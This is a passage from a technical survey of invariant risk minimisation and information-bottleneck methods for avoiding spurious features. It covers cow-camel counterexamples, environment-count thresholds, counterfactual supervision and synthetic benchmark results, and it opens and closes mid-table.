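| IB-ERM or IB-IRM, entropy | $(0, 1)$ | 50% | $(0, 1)$ | 100% |

Margin explains the first row. In the first example, the background has the larger margin, 2 against 1, so the max-margin classifier labels the test camels "cow". In the second example, the invariant feature has a margin of 2, while the smallest background value is 0.5. Gradient descent on the logistic loss would therefore eventually make no test errors, although ERM counts as a failure in the theorem.

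In the second example, penalising variance does less damage than penalising entropy, which it replaces. The variance penalty is smallest when the scores are equal, and the background alone cannot give equal scores because its size differs between the two environments. The best compromise uses both features and mislabels only the animals with $Z_{\text{inv}} = \pm 2$.

### Does the squared loss solve the problem?

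The invariance constraint depends on the loss, and the second counterexample relies on the 0-1 loss. Under the squared loss, a classifier that uses only the background predicts $\pm 1$ by multiplying the background by a slope. The best slope is 1 in the first environment, where the background is $\pm 1$, and 2 in the second, where it is $\pm 0.5$. No single slope is best in both, so using only the background violates the constraint. Among the linear predictors that satisfy the constraint, $0.31\,Z_{\text{inv}}$ has the lowest loss, and it makes no test errors.

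In the first counterexample, the squared loss does not help. The background is $-2$ for all training camels and $2$ for all training cows, so a slope of one half gives zero loss in both environments. Under the squared loss, this is the only solution of both ERM and IRM.

Even in the second counterexample, IRM succeeds only because the size of the background happens to differ between environments, and the model allows the size of an invariant feature to differ too. Suppose the data stay the same but the true labelling rule is the sign of the second feature. The training labels don't change, and support overlap still holds. IRM with the squared loss would again choose the first feature, which would now give the wrong label for every test picture.

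As in the impossibility theorem, no algorithm can use the training data to tell the two rules apart. Here the two rules give opposite labels for every test picture, so any classifier has an error of at least 50% under one of them. Entropy, margin and squared loss are different ways of guessing which feature is invariant. To do better than a guess, a method needs data in which the two features disagree, or other knowledge about them.

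### Why separability is common in high dimensions

Separability requires only that some combination of the many dimensions of a photograph's background always agree with the label, so it can hold even if no single background feature does.

Suppose that in each environment all cows have the same background vector and all camels have another. With $n$ environments there are $2n$ such vectors. If the background has $o$ dimensions, a classifier with weight vector $u$ on the background gives every vector the correct score if

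$$u \cdot z_i = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 2n.$$

These are $2n$ equations in $o$ unknowns. When $2n \le o$ and the vectors are linearly independent, as random vectors almost always are, the equations have a solution however we assign the labels. Deng and Jia therefore warn that the spurious features probably separate the labels when there are fewer than $o/2$ environments. Their experiment illustrates the reason, which is that $o$ distinct points drawn at random in $o$ dimensions are very likely to be linearly separable however we divide them into two classes.

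Separation often remains possible well beyond this threshold. For $N$ points drawn independently from a continuous distribution that is symmetric about the origin, the probability that a hyperplane through the origin separates two given classes is

$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{o-1} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

With $o = 100$ and two points per environment, this gives the following probabilities:

| Environments | Probability of separation |
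|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 100% |
| 90 | 93% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 110 | 9% |

Separation becomes unlikely only once there are more environments than background dimensions.

Random points are a simplified model of real backgrounds. Real backgrounds vary within an environment, so each environment contributes many more than two points. If some cows stand on exactly the same kind of sand as the camels, adding dimensions cannot make the full distributions separable. But two pictures in a finite training set rarely have identical backgrounds, so a classifier can separate the examples by background whenever there are at least as many dimensions as examples, even if this amounts to memorising them.

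The threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found for IRM has a similar origin, although the classes in their model overlap. Given the label, their spurious features in environment $e$ are normally distributed with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ in every direction. For a combination $u \cdot z$ of these features, with $\|u\| = 1$ and equally common classes, the log-odds of a cow are

$$\frac{2\,(u \cdot \mu_e)}{\sigma_e^2}\,(u \cdot z).$$

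The same classifier is therefore optimal in every environment if $u \cdot \mu_e / \sigma_e^2$ is the same in all of them. This condition gives one equation per environment, so a suitable $u$ generally exists when there are no more environments than spurious dimensions. Such a $u$ satisfies the IRM constraint even under the logistic loss and without perfect separation. Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that, in this case, a predictor that uses only spurious features can have a lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor.

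Their threshold is $o$ environments instead of $o/2$ because the two classes have opposite means, so each environment adds only one independent vector. In Deng and Jia's random model, each environment adds two.

By the same count, the squared loss stops helping in the second counterexample if the background has two dimensions instead of one, because there are only two environments. Suppose cows have background $(1, 0.5)$ in the first environment and $(0.5, 1)$ in the second, and camels have the negatives of these values. A classifier with weights $(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3})$ on the background gives every cow a score of exactly $1$ and every camel a score of $-1$ in both environments. Its squared loss is zero, so both ERM and IRM select it, but it is always wrong when the backgrounds are reversed.

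Zhou and colleagues describe the variety that the environments need in terms of a matrix. In their regression model, let $\mu^{(e)}_{\text{sp}}$ be the mean of the spurious features in environment $e$, and let

$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e < e'} \big(\mu^{(e)}_{\text{sp}} - \mu^{(e')}_{\text{sp}}\big)\big(\mu^{(e)}_{\text{sp}} - \mu^{(e')}_{\text{sp}}\big)^{\top}.$$

The smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{F}$ measures how much the environments differ in the spurious direction where they differ least. The sample-size result requires this eigenvalue to be large enough. The differences between the means of $n$ environments span at most $n-1$ dimensions, so the eigenvalue is zero unless there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Even then, it is close to zero if the environments all differ in roughly the same direction.

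In practice, IRMv1 can accept a spurious representation even if it doesn't separate the classes exactly. A theorem in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* shows that when the training environments are very similar, a model that relies on spurious features can satisfy a slightly relaxed version of the IRMv1 constraint if its loss in those environments is sufficiently low, though not necessarily zero.

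### Counterfactual supervision

Because the training data don't show which of the two features is spurious, Deng and Jia ask a person. Their method, the counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck (CSIB), changes a feature in an existing example, and the person says what the label would then be. If the label stays the same, the feature is spurious.

The method has five steps:

1. Apply IB-ERM to the training data. The result is a linear representation $\Phi^*$ that uses as little information as possible, together with a classifier.
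2. Find the directions in the input space that $\Phi^*$ uses. A singular value decomposition $\Phi^* = U\Lambda V^{\top}$ provides them. If $\Phi^*$ has rank $r$, the first $r$ columns of $V$ are the directions in use, and the remaining columns are those that $\Phi^*$ ignores.
3. Take one random training example and make two altered copies. Set the $r$ coordinates in use to a large negative number $-M$ in one copy and to $M$ in the other, and leave the remaining coordinates unchanged.
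4. Ask a person to label both copies.
5. If the labels differ, keep the representation and stop. If they are the same, remove the $r$ directions from the data and return to step 1.

In later rounds, the method restores the example's removed coordinates before showing the copies, so the person always sees a complete input.

In the second counterexample, the first round selects the background. Suppose the example is a cow with $Z_{\text{inv}} = 3$ and $Z_{\text{spu}} = 1$. The copies have $Z_{\text{inv}} = 3$ and backgrounds of $-M$ and $M$. The person labels both "cow", so the method discards the background. Only $Z_{\text{inv}}$ is left in the second round. Setting it to $-M$ and $M$ gives a camel and a cow, and the method stops with the correct classifier after four labels in total. In general, each discarded representation removes at least one spurious dimension, so there are at most $o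 + 1$ rounds with two labels each.

CSIB does not use the invariance constraint and can work with data from a single environment. Its altered examples act as a new environment in which background and label disagree. If we add the two labelled copies from the first round to the training set, an error-free classifier with weights $a$ and $b$ on the invariant and spurious features must satisfy $3a \pm Mb > 0$, that is, $|b| < 3a/M$. When $M$ is large, $b$ must therefore be very small relative to $a$, even under plain ERM. The bottleneck identifies which direction to alter, which is harder when the input has many dimensions and mixes the features.

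### What the method guarantees and requires

Deng and Jia proved that CSIB with $r^{\text{th}} = q$ solves the worst-case problem for their chosen set of test environments. The invariant features have to be bounded and strictly separate the training classes. Instead of support overlap, the theorem uses their weaker condition that every classifier on the invariant features that is optimal in training is also optimal at test. It covers three relations between the features:

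- The background is a linear function of the invariant features plus noise, as in the guarantee for IB-IRM.
- The invariant features are a linear function of the background plus noise, as in the first counterexample.
- The background depends on the label, as in the second counterexample, and separates the training classes.

The proof assumes that the mixing matrix $S$ is orthogonal, like a rotation. This assumption matters because the method alters the input along the directions that the representation uses, and under other mixings this can change the animal as well. Suppose the inputs are $X_1 = Z_{\text{inv}}$ and $X_2 = Z_{\text{inv}} + Z_{\text{spu}}$. The background is then $X_2 - X_1$, and the method alters it by moving $X_1$ and $X_2$ in opposite directions. But $X_1$ is the animal's shape, so one copy becomes a cow and the other a camel. Their labels differ, so the method keeps the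 background.

The test in step 4 also assumes that IB-ERM returns a feature that is either purely invariant or purely spurious. Exact entropy minimisation returns such a feature in both counterexamples, but Deng and Jia's implementation penalises variance instead. In the second counterexample, this gave weights of $(0.10, 0.26)$, which mix the two features. Altering this mixture also changes the animal's shape, so the labels differ. The method then stops with a classifier that mislabels a third of the test pictures. Deng and Jia consider effective entropy minimisation the key to the method's success.

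Labelling mistakes can also cause errors. If a person independently mislabels 5% of pictures, exactly one of the two labels is wrong in 9.5% of rounds, and the method then either keeps a spurious feature or discards an invariant one. Asking several people to label each picture would reduce this risk and add little work, because each round needs only two labels.

The larger difficulty is that someone must be able to label the altered inputs. In a linear model with known features, it is clear what a cow on a background of $-M$ would be. But adding a large multiple of some pixel pattern to a photograph could produce an image that nobody recognises. Deng and Jia's guarantee covers only linear representations and linear classifiers. For images, they suggest first learning a representation that is a linear mixture of the invariant and spurious features, then applying CSIB to it. Learning such a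 representation is an unsolved problem in general, and a person would still need a way to turn the altered representation back into a picture to label it.

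## When the invariant features only partly determine the label

In most of the examples so far, the invariant features determined the label up to random labelling errors, so also using the background did not make a classifier more accurate. When the invariant features only partly determine the label, a classifier that also uses the background has lower training error than the invariant classifier. ERM therefore uses the background whatever the margins are, and the invariance constraint is needed to prevent this.

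### The exclusive-or example

Ahuja and colleagues use a small example to show why the information bottleneck can't replace the invariance constraint. All variables are 0 or 1, and the exclusive-or $a \oplus b$ is 1 when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1:

$$Y = X_1 \oplus X_2 \oplus N, \qquad X_{\text{spu}} = Y \oplus V.$$

The invariant bits $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The noise $N$ is 1 with probability $q$ in every environment. The noise $V$ is 1 with probability $c_e$, which differs between environments, so how often the spurious bit matches the label also differs. Let $q = 0.25$, and let $c_e$ be 0.1 and 0.2 in two training environments and 0.9 at test.

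Neither invariant bit predicts the label by itself, but their exclusive-or matches it 75% of the time. The spurious bit matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. The probabilities in the table are those of $Y = 1$ when all the evidence in the kept features points to 1.

| Features kept | Entropy (bits) | Probability of $Y=1$ in the two training environments | Training error | Test error |
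|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both invariant bits | 2 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 25% | 25% |
| Spurious bit | 1 | 0.90 and 0.80 | 15% | 90% |
| All three | 2.91 | 0.96 and 0.92 | 15% | 90% |

The spurious bit has lower entropy and lower training error, so the bottleneck alone selects it. The entropy gap depends on the representation passing both invariant bits to the classifier. If the representation outputs only their exclusive-or, its entropy is 1 bit, the same as the spurious bit's. The bottleneck then favours neither feature, but minimising training error still selects the spurious bit.

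Requiring the label's conditional probability to be invariant corrects this. Only the first row has the same probability in both environments, so under the logistic or squared loss the constraint excludes the other two. The constraint also allows representations that keep no bits or only one invariant bit, but these have an error of 50%, so a limit on risk excludes them. This limit must be looser than with fully informative features, where the right limit was the lowest error any classifier could reach. Here that would be 15%, which no invariant predictor can reach.

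The correction also works only if $c_e$ differs between the training environments. If it were 0.1 in both, the constraint would allow the spurious bit. For this reason, Grunenwald and colleagues gave their planted shortcuts a different strength in each environment.

### Would the 0-1 loss be enough?

This argument fails under the 0-1 loss, as it did in the introductory example with two countries. As long as $c_e$ is below one half, the best rule for the spurious bit is "predict $Y = X_{\text{spu}}$" in every environment. The bit therefore satisfies the constraint, and the outer level of IRM selects it because its error is lower.

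A third training environment with $c_e = 0.4$ would not change this, because the same rule would still be best for the spurious bit and its average error of 23% would still be below 25%. With $c_e = 0.6$, the best rule is reversed, so the constraint excludes the bit. Under the 0-1 loss, excluding the bit therefore requires a training environment where it is wrong more often than right. Under the logistic loss, any difference in $c_e$ between environments is enough in principle.

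### An example that needs both constraints

Ahuja and colleagues combine this example with the four-point example. There is one invariant bit and two kinds of spurious bit:

$$Y = X_{\text{inv}} \oplus N, \qquad X_{\text{spu},1} = X_{\text{inv}} \oplus W, \qquad X_{\text{spu},2} = Y \oplus V.$$

For instance, $X_{\text{inv}}$ could be the animal's shape, $X_{\text{spu},1}$ the ground it stands on, and $X_{\text{spu},2}$ a file name that the labeller typed after choosing the label. Once the shape is known, the ground adds no information about the label, but the file name does because it also reflects the noise in the label. Ahuja and colleagues analyse this case in an appendix using the cross-entropy loss, which avoids the problem with the 0-1 loss.

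Suppose the label disagrees with the shape 25% of the time, the ground disagrees with the shape 10% of the time, and the file name disagrees with the label 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. The log-loss below is the lowest a single classifier can reach on the pooled data.

| Features kept | Invariant? | Entropy (bits) | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0 | 0.693 |
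| Shape | Yes | 1 | 0.562 |
| Ground | Yes | 1 | 0.611 |
| Shape and ground | Yes | 1.47 | 0.562 |
| File name | No | 1 | 0.423 |
| Shape and file name | No | 1.91 | 0.354 |

ERM uses the shape and the file name. So does IB-ERM if its risk limit equals ERM's loss. IRM excludes the file name but scores the shape alone and the shape with the ground equally, so it can return a classifier that fails on new kinds of ground. IB-IRM selects the shape alone if its risk limit is between 0.562 and 0.611. With a looser limit, it could select the ground alone instead, because the ground then also qualifies and has the same entropy as the shape.

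Ahuja and colleagues proved that IRM fails and IB-IRM succeeds in a version with any number of binary features. The proof covers only representations that select a subset of the features, so it does not apply to inputs that mix the features.

Ahuja and colleagues proved that in linear regression with partially informative invariant features, IB-IRM has the same guarantee as IRM, while ERM and IB-ERM fail. In the earlier regression example, the invariance constraint left only the zero predictor and the correct one, and a limit on risk removes the zero predictor, so the bottleneck isn't needed. Since we rarely know how informative the invariant features are, Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM, the only one of the four methods with a guarantee in both cases.

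### How many environments the constraint needs

With one spurious bit, two environments were enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues studied what happens with many spurious features. Their full model, with labels coded as $\pm 1$, is

$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{\text{inv}},\, \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 I), \qquad z_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The two vectors are independent given the label, and only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary between environments. The classes overlap, so the invariant features are partially informative. If the classes are equally common, the optimal invariant predictor has an error of $Q(\|\mu_{\text{inv}}\|/\sigma_{\text{inv}})$, where $Q(t)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$.

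As explained earlier, a combination $u \cdot z_{\text{spu}}$ with $\|u\| = 1$ satisfies the constraint if $u \cdot \mu_e / \sigma_e^2$ has the same value $\tilde{\mu}$ in every training environment. Suppose there are two spurious dimensions and two environments, with $\mu_1 = (2, 1)$, $\mu_2 = (1, 2)$ and unit variances. Then $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $\tilde{\mu} = 2.12$ in both. If $\|\mu_{\text{inv}}\|/\sigma_{\text{inv}} = 1$, the errors are as follows:

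| Features used | Training error | Test error with $\mu_e$ reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant only | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Spurious only | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| Both | 1.0% | 93.2% |

All three classifiers satisfy the constraint, and IRM selects the last because it has the lowest training risk. If we add a third environment with $\mu_3 = (2, -1)$, no non-zero $u$ gives the same value for all three means, so only classifiers that ignore the spurious features satisfy the constraint.

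This is the threshold given earlier, that IRM needs more environments than spurious dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved it for linear mixing and linear representations, under mild conditions on the means and variances.

With equally common classes, a classifier that uses only the combination $u \cdot z_{\text{spu}}$ has a lower error than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

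$$\sigma_e\,\tilde{\mu} > \frac{\|\mu_{\text{inv}}\|}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}},$$

which means that the spurious combination separates the classes by more standard deviations than the invariant features do. In simulations with unit variances, this typically remained true until the number of environments was about the number of spurious dimensions minus the number of invariant ones. For 100 spurious and 10 invariant dimensions, that would be around 90 environments.

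They also trained IRM on data from the model, with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% as long as their link to the label held. When that link was reversed, IRM generally did as badly as ERM with up to six training environments, but came close to the optimal invariant predictor with seven or more. Training was unstable, though, and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers tuned $\lambda$ and the learning rate carefully.

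### Non-linear representations

For non-linear representations, counting environments no longer helps. The predictor mentioned earlier, which behaves like the invariant one in training and like ERM elsewhere, works by checking where an input lies. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon\, d_s}$ around $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$ for every training environment, where $d_s$ is the number of spurious dimensions, $\epsilon > 1$, and all variances are 1. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the invariant features. Outside them, it outputs everything. The share of training inputs outside the balls is at most

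$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_s \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 2$, $p_\epsilon$ is about four in a million for 100 spurious dimensions and below $10^{-54}$ for 1,000. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of $p_\epsilon$, so no realistic amount of data would reveal the difference.

In a test environment whose mean is far from all the training means and their negatives, nearly every input lies outside the balls. With ten training environments, 100 dimensions and a distance of at least 44, the predictor matches ERM on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the training environments are similar enough and the test environment reverses their correlations strongly enough, the predictor's test error exceeds 97%.

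The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but it does not show that training finds it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can memorise where each one lies.

### When IRMv1 accepts a predictor that IRM rejects

Kamath and colleagues found that IRM can fail with only two binary features, and that adding environments doesn't fix the failure. In this case, described earlier, the fixed-multiplier version of IRM had a higher test loss than ERM. The invariant feature $x_1$ agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while the spurious feature $x_2$ agrees with it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. Léon Bottou, who co-proposed IRM, supplied a short derivation.

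Code all variables as $\pm 1$, and let $a = \mathbb{E}[x_1 y]$ and $b_e = \mathbb{E}^e[x_2 y]$. For the score $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ under the squared loss, the derivative with respect to the multiplier is zero when

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab_e\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1 + b_e\,w_2.$$

Subtracting this equation for two environments with different $b_e$ leaves $2a\,w_1w_2 = w_2$. If $w_2 = 0$, then $w_1$ is 0 or $a$, which gives the zero predictor and the correct one. Otherwise

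$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

These extra solutions exist when $a^2 > \tfrac{1}{2}$, that is, when $x_1$ disagrees with the label less than 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). Without noise, the solutions are $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \pm\tfrac{1}{2})$, the two mixtures from the four-point example. Here $a = 0.8$, so the weights are $(0.625, \pm 0.331)$.

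When both features point to $+1$, the solution with positive $w_2$ has a score of 0.956, slightly above the average label of 0.946 in the first environment. When only $x_1$ points to $+1$, the score is 0.294, below the average label of 0.385. These errors cancel in the derivative, but full IRM checks each score separately and rejects this predictor.

IRMv1 with a large $\lambda$ selects a solution that relies on $x_2$, because its training losses of 0.15 and 0.17 are below the correct predictor's 0.18. This solution relies on $x_2$ more than ERM's does, which has a spurious weight of 0.246. Adding environments doesn't remove it, because each one adds the same kind of equation, which all four solutions already satisfy. IRMv1 prefers it as long as $x_2$ agrees with the label more than about 71% of the time on average.

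This predictor has a higher loss than the correct one but the same accuracy. Whenever there is noise, $w_1$ is larger than $|w_2|$, so the predictor always has the same sign as $x_1$, and both predictors are wrong on 10% of cases. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these frequencies, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage became more visible when the network processed digit and colour separately.

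Sampling error from limited data causes a further problem. Kamath and colleagues imitated it in an example with 25% noise and three environments by changing the frequencies by at most half a percentage point. Only the zero predictor then satisfied the exact fixed-multiplier constraint. IRMv1 gave nearly the same results as before the change when $\lambda$ was small, but jumped to the zero predictor when $\lambda$ was large.

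### The role of margin and entropy

Margins cause none of these failures, because the classes overlap. Even with unlimited data, no classifier can separate them, so the logistic loss has a finite optimum. Training for longer or rescaling a feature does not change which predictor is optimal. Margins matter again when a large model fits a finite training set perfectly, as in the theorem of Wald and colleagues.

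In the exclusive-or example, the bottleneck selects the wrong predictor because that predictor has low entropy. The failures found by Rosenfeld and colleagues and by Kamath and colleagues occur without any entropy term. In the two-feature case, an entropy term could even help. The correct predictor has two possible scores and an entropy of 1 bit, while the mixed one has four and about 1.85 bits, so minimising entropy with a risk limit of 0.18 selects the correct predictor.

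Adding a variance penalty to the loss does not have this effect. If the fixed-multiplier constraint holds exactly, then $\mathbb{E}[s^2] = \mathbb{E}[ys]$, and the squared loss plus $\gamma$ times the variance equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \big(\gamma - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\,\mathrm{Var}(s).$$

For $\gamma$ below one half, the method selects the predictor with the largest variance, which is the mixed one at 0.68. For $\gamma$ above one half, it selects the zero predictor. The correct predictor has a variance of 0.64, so the method does not select it for any value of $\gamma$.

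Kamath and colleagues also describe a case where full IRM selects the wrong one of two invariant features. Each feature takes the values $-1$, 0 and 1, and the average label is 0.3 times the feature's value in every environment. The first feature is always uniform. The second is 0 with probability $\tfrac{1}{3} + 2\theta_e$, so it becomes useless as $\theta_e$ approaches $\tfrac{1}{3}$. The squared loss is 0.47 for the first feature and $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta_e$ for the second. If $\theta_e$ is negative in all training environments, IRM selects the second feature, although the first has the lower worst-case loss. The bottleneck would also select the second feature, since at $\theta_e = -0.1$ its entropy is 1.43 bits, compared with 1.58 for the first.

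### Using spurious features safely

Dropping the spurious features gives up real information. In the exclusive-or example, a spurious bit that is wrong 90% of the time at test would be a better guide than the invariant bits if we knew to reverse it. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows how to learn this from unlabelled test data, given a predictor that uses only stable (invariant) features. The method, Stable Feature Boosting, has three conditions:

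- The relation between the stable features and the label is the same at test as in training.
- The stable features carry some information about the label at test.
- The stable and spurious features are independent given the label, within each environment.

The stable predictor first produces a provisional label $\hat{Y}$ for each test input, drawn at random with the predicted probabilities. Let $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_0$ be the accuracies of these labels on cows ($Y = 1$) and camels ($Y = 0$). The method can estimate both from the predictor's own probabilities. Under the three conditions,

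$$P(Y=1 \mid X_{\text{spu}}) = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid X_{\text{spu}}) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose the classes are equally common, the shape is right 75% of the time, and only 10% of test animals on grass are cows. The provisional labels are right with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. The share of animals on grass provisionally labelled "cow" is therefore $0.1 \times 0.625 + 0.9 \times 0.375 = 0.4$. The formula gives $(0.4 - 0.375)/0.25 = 0.1$, which is the true probability, even though 37.5% of the provisional labels are wrong.

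The method combines the features by adding their log-odds and subtracting the overall log-odds of the class, which are zero here. A cow-shaped animal on grass has log-odds of $1.10 - 2.20 = -1.10$, so the classifier predicts "camel". Its accuracy rises from 75% to 90%.

In an experiment with these frequencies, ERM had a test accuracy of 9.9%, IRM 74.9% and Stable Feature Boosting 89.2%. Stable Feature Boosting also reached 88.6% on a second synthetic dataset that violates the independence condition. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it was best or joint best on three of the four styles. On a medical image dataset, all methods performed similarly once tuned.

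Violating the independence condition can reduce accuracy, however, as the ground in the combined example shows. The ground matches the shape even when the shape disagrees with the label. Among animals on grass, 70% of the provisional labels are then "cow", and the formula gives 1.3, which the method cuts to 1. The classifier would treat grass as proof of a cow, and its accuracy would fall from 75% to 70%. To avoid this, the method penalises dependence between the two sets of features during training.

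The stable predictor's probabilities also have to be accurate. If it assigned 95% probability to predictions that are right only 75% of the time, the method would estimate the probability of a cow on grass at 0.28 instead of 0.1. The overconfident shape evidence would then outweigh the background, and accuracy would stay at 75%. IRMv1 can return such a predictor, with the right signs but the wrong probabilities, so *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* recalibrates the stable predictor before using it.

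## Experiments that vary margin and entropy

The analysis so far predicts that ERM and IRM will rely on the background when the animal's shape has much smaller values, and that an entropy penalty will correct this unless the shape is the more varied feature. Researchers have tested both predictions on synthetic data, where they know which feature is invariant. The main results agree with the predictions, but several depend on how the researchers built and tuned their models.

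### The cow-camel test

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) proposed six small linear problems that a method for learning invariant features should be able to solve. In one of them, the cow-camel test, each "picture" is a list of ten numbers, five for the animal and five for the background. The animal's numbers cluster around 0.01 for a cow and $-0.01$ for a camel. The background's numbers cluster around 1 for grass and $-1$ for sand, with the same noise relative to their size. The label is the sign of the sum of the animal's numbers, so those numbers determine it completely.

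In the three training environments, the background agrees with the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of pictures, and cows make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the animals. The shape's small scale causes the slow learning calculated earlier for $a = 0.01$.

Aubin and colleagues drew 10,000 pictures per environment and trained each method for 10,000 steps with Adam. They tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, such as the penalty strength, and kept the one with the lowest error on held-out pictures from the training environments. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times. At test time they shuffled the backgrounds among the pictures within each environment.

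Shuffling makes the background uninformative, whereas most of the earlier examples reversed it. A classifier that uses only the background is therefore still right about half the time. If the background agrees with the animal with probability $p$ in training and cows make up a share $c$ of the animals, this classifier's test error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - 2(2p-1)\big(c - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2.$$

This gives 0.43, 0.50 and 0.42 in the three environments, an average of 0.45. A method with an error of 0.45 on this test has therefore learned nothing useful about the shape.

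Ahuja and colleagues ran the test with the same protocol and added their two bottleneck methods. They also ran scrambled versions, in which a random rotation mixes the ten numbers, and a second test with moving backgrounds, described below. The table gives average test errors.

| Test | Environments | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow-camel | 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
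| Cow-camel, scrambled | 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Cow-camel | 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Cow-camel, scrambled | 6 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Moving background | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Moving background | 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

With three environments, the cow-camel results agree with the theory. IRM does no better than a classifier that uses only the background, ERM does slightly better, and both bottleneck methods make almost no errors. The ERM and IRM results match those of Aubin and colleagues, who also tested two other invariance methods and found errors of about 0.45 for both.

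Aubin and colleagues trained a model, which they called the oracle, on pictures with shuffled backgrounds. Its error was 0.00, so the shape is easy to learn when the background is uninformative. But the oracle had an easier task than ERM, because even a tiny weight on the shape is enough without an informative background. ERM has to make the shape's contribution to the score larger than that of a background it has already learned.

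### What more environments change

With six environments, IB-IRM's error on the cow-camel test rises from 0.00 to 0.43, while IB-ERM's stays at 0.02. The guarantee for fully informative features covers both methods and any number of environments, so it does not explain this difference. IB-ERM is also a special case of IB-IRM, with zero weight on the invariance penalty.

In each repetition, Ahuja and colleagues chose among 20 hyperparameter settings by their error on held-out training pictures. A classifier that uses only the background mislabels about 4% of these pictures, while one that has learned the shape mislabels none, so they would have selected a setting that led to the shape if there had been one. In most repetitions, then, none of the settings did. The average of 0.43 and its standard deviation of 0.11 are about what we would expect if training found the shape in 7% of repetitions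 and only the background in the rest.

The failure therefore comes from the optimisation or the range of settings, not the set of optimal solutions. When Ahuja and colleagues switched each penalty on and off with six environments, the bottleneck penalty helped most on this test. Discussing an image dataset rather than this test, they suggest that when IB-IRM falls behind IB-ERM, better tuning could put more weight on the bottleneck penalty. They advise using IB-IRM when we do not know how informative the invariant features are, but this advice is harder to follow than the theory implies because the method has two penalties to balance.

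Adding environments does not help IRM on the cow-camel test, as expected from the argument about the wedge of error-free classifiers, but it does help on the moving-background test (Example 3 of Aubin and colleagues). In the second test, the two classes have shape values around $0.1$ and $-0.1$ with some overlap, so shape only partly identifies the class. Each environment has its own randomly chosen pair of opposite background vectors, which separate the classes almost perfectly.

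With five background dimensions, a single set of background weights can work in all environments when there are three, but generally not when there are six. IRM's error falls from 0.48 to 0.14, compared with 0.33 for ERM. Aubin and colleagues also found that IRM approached the best possible error at about six environments, which fits the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Ahuja and colleagues ran a regression test with three environments, where theory favours IRM, and found a mean squared error of 11.2 for IRM, 13.4 for ERM and 10.4 for the oracle.

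### Three datasets with different margins and entropies

Deng and Jia built three datasets to vary margin and entropy. They number them Examples 1 to 3, but only Example 1 corresponds to one of the tests above, namely Example 2 of Aubin and colleagues. Descriptive names avoid the confusion:

| Dataset | Number in Deng and Jia | Margin of shape compared with background | Entropy of shape compared with background |
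|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect cow-camel | Example 1 | Much smaller | Lower |
| Noisy shape | Example 2 | About equal | Higher |
| Large shape | Example 3 | Much larger | Higher |

The perfect cow-camel data come from the cow-camel test with $p = 1$, so every training cow stands on grass and every training camel on sand. In the noisy-shape data, each background number is within a few hundredths of $5$ or $-5$. The shape equals the background plus a shift of $\pm 3$, $\pm 2$ or $\pm 1$, depending on the environment, plus normally distributed noise. In the large-shape data, the shape's numbers are centred on $\pm 10$ with a standard deviation of 10, and the background is a small number that depends on the label and a random shift. All three datasets have five shape and five background dimensions, and the background separates the training classes perfectly or almost perfectly.

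Deng and Jia compared ERM, IRM, the two bottleneck methods and CSIB, their own method, in which a person labels altered examples. Each cell gives the test errors with one, three and six training environments.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect cow-camel | 0.50 / 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.23 / 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.31 / 0.23 / 0.37 | 0.23 / 0.22 / 0.22 |
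| Same, scrambled | 0.50 / 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.35 | 0.30 / 0.27 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.35 |
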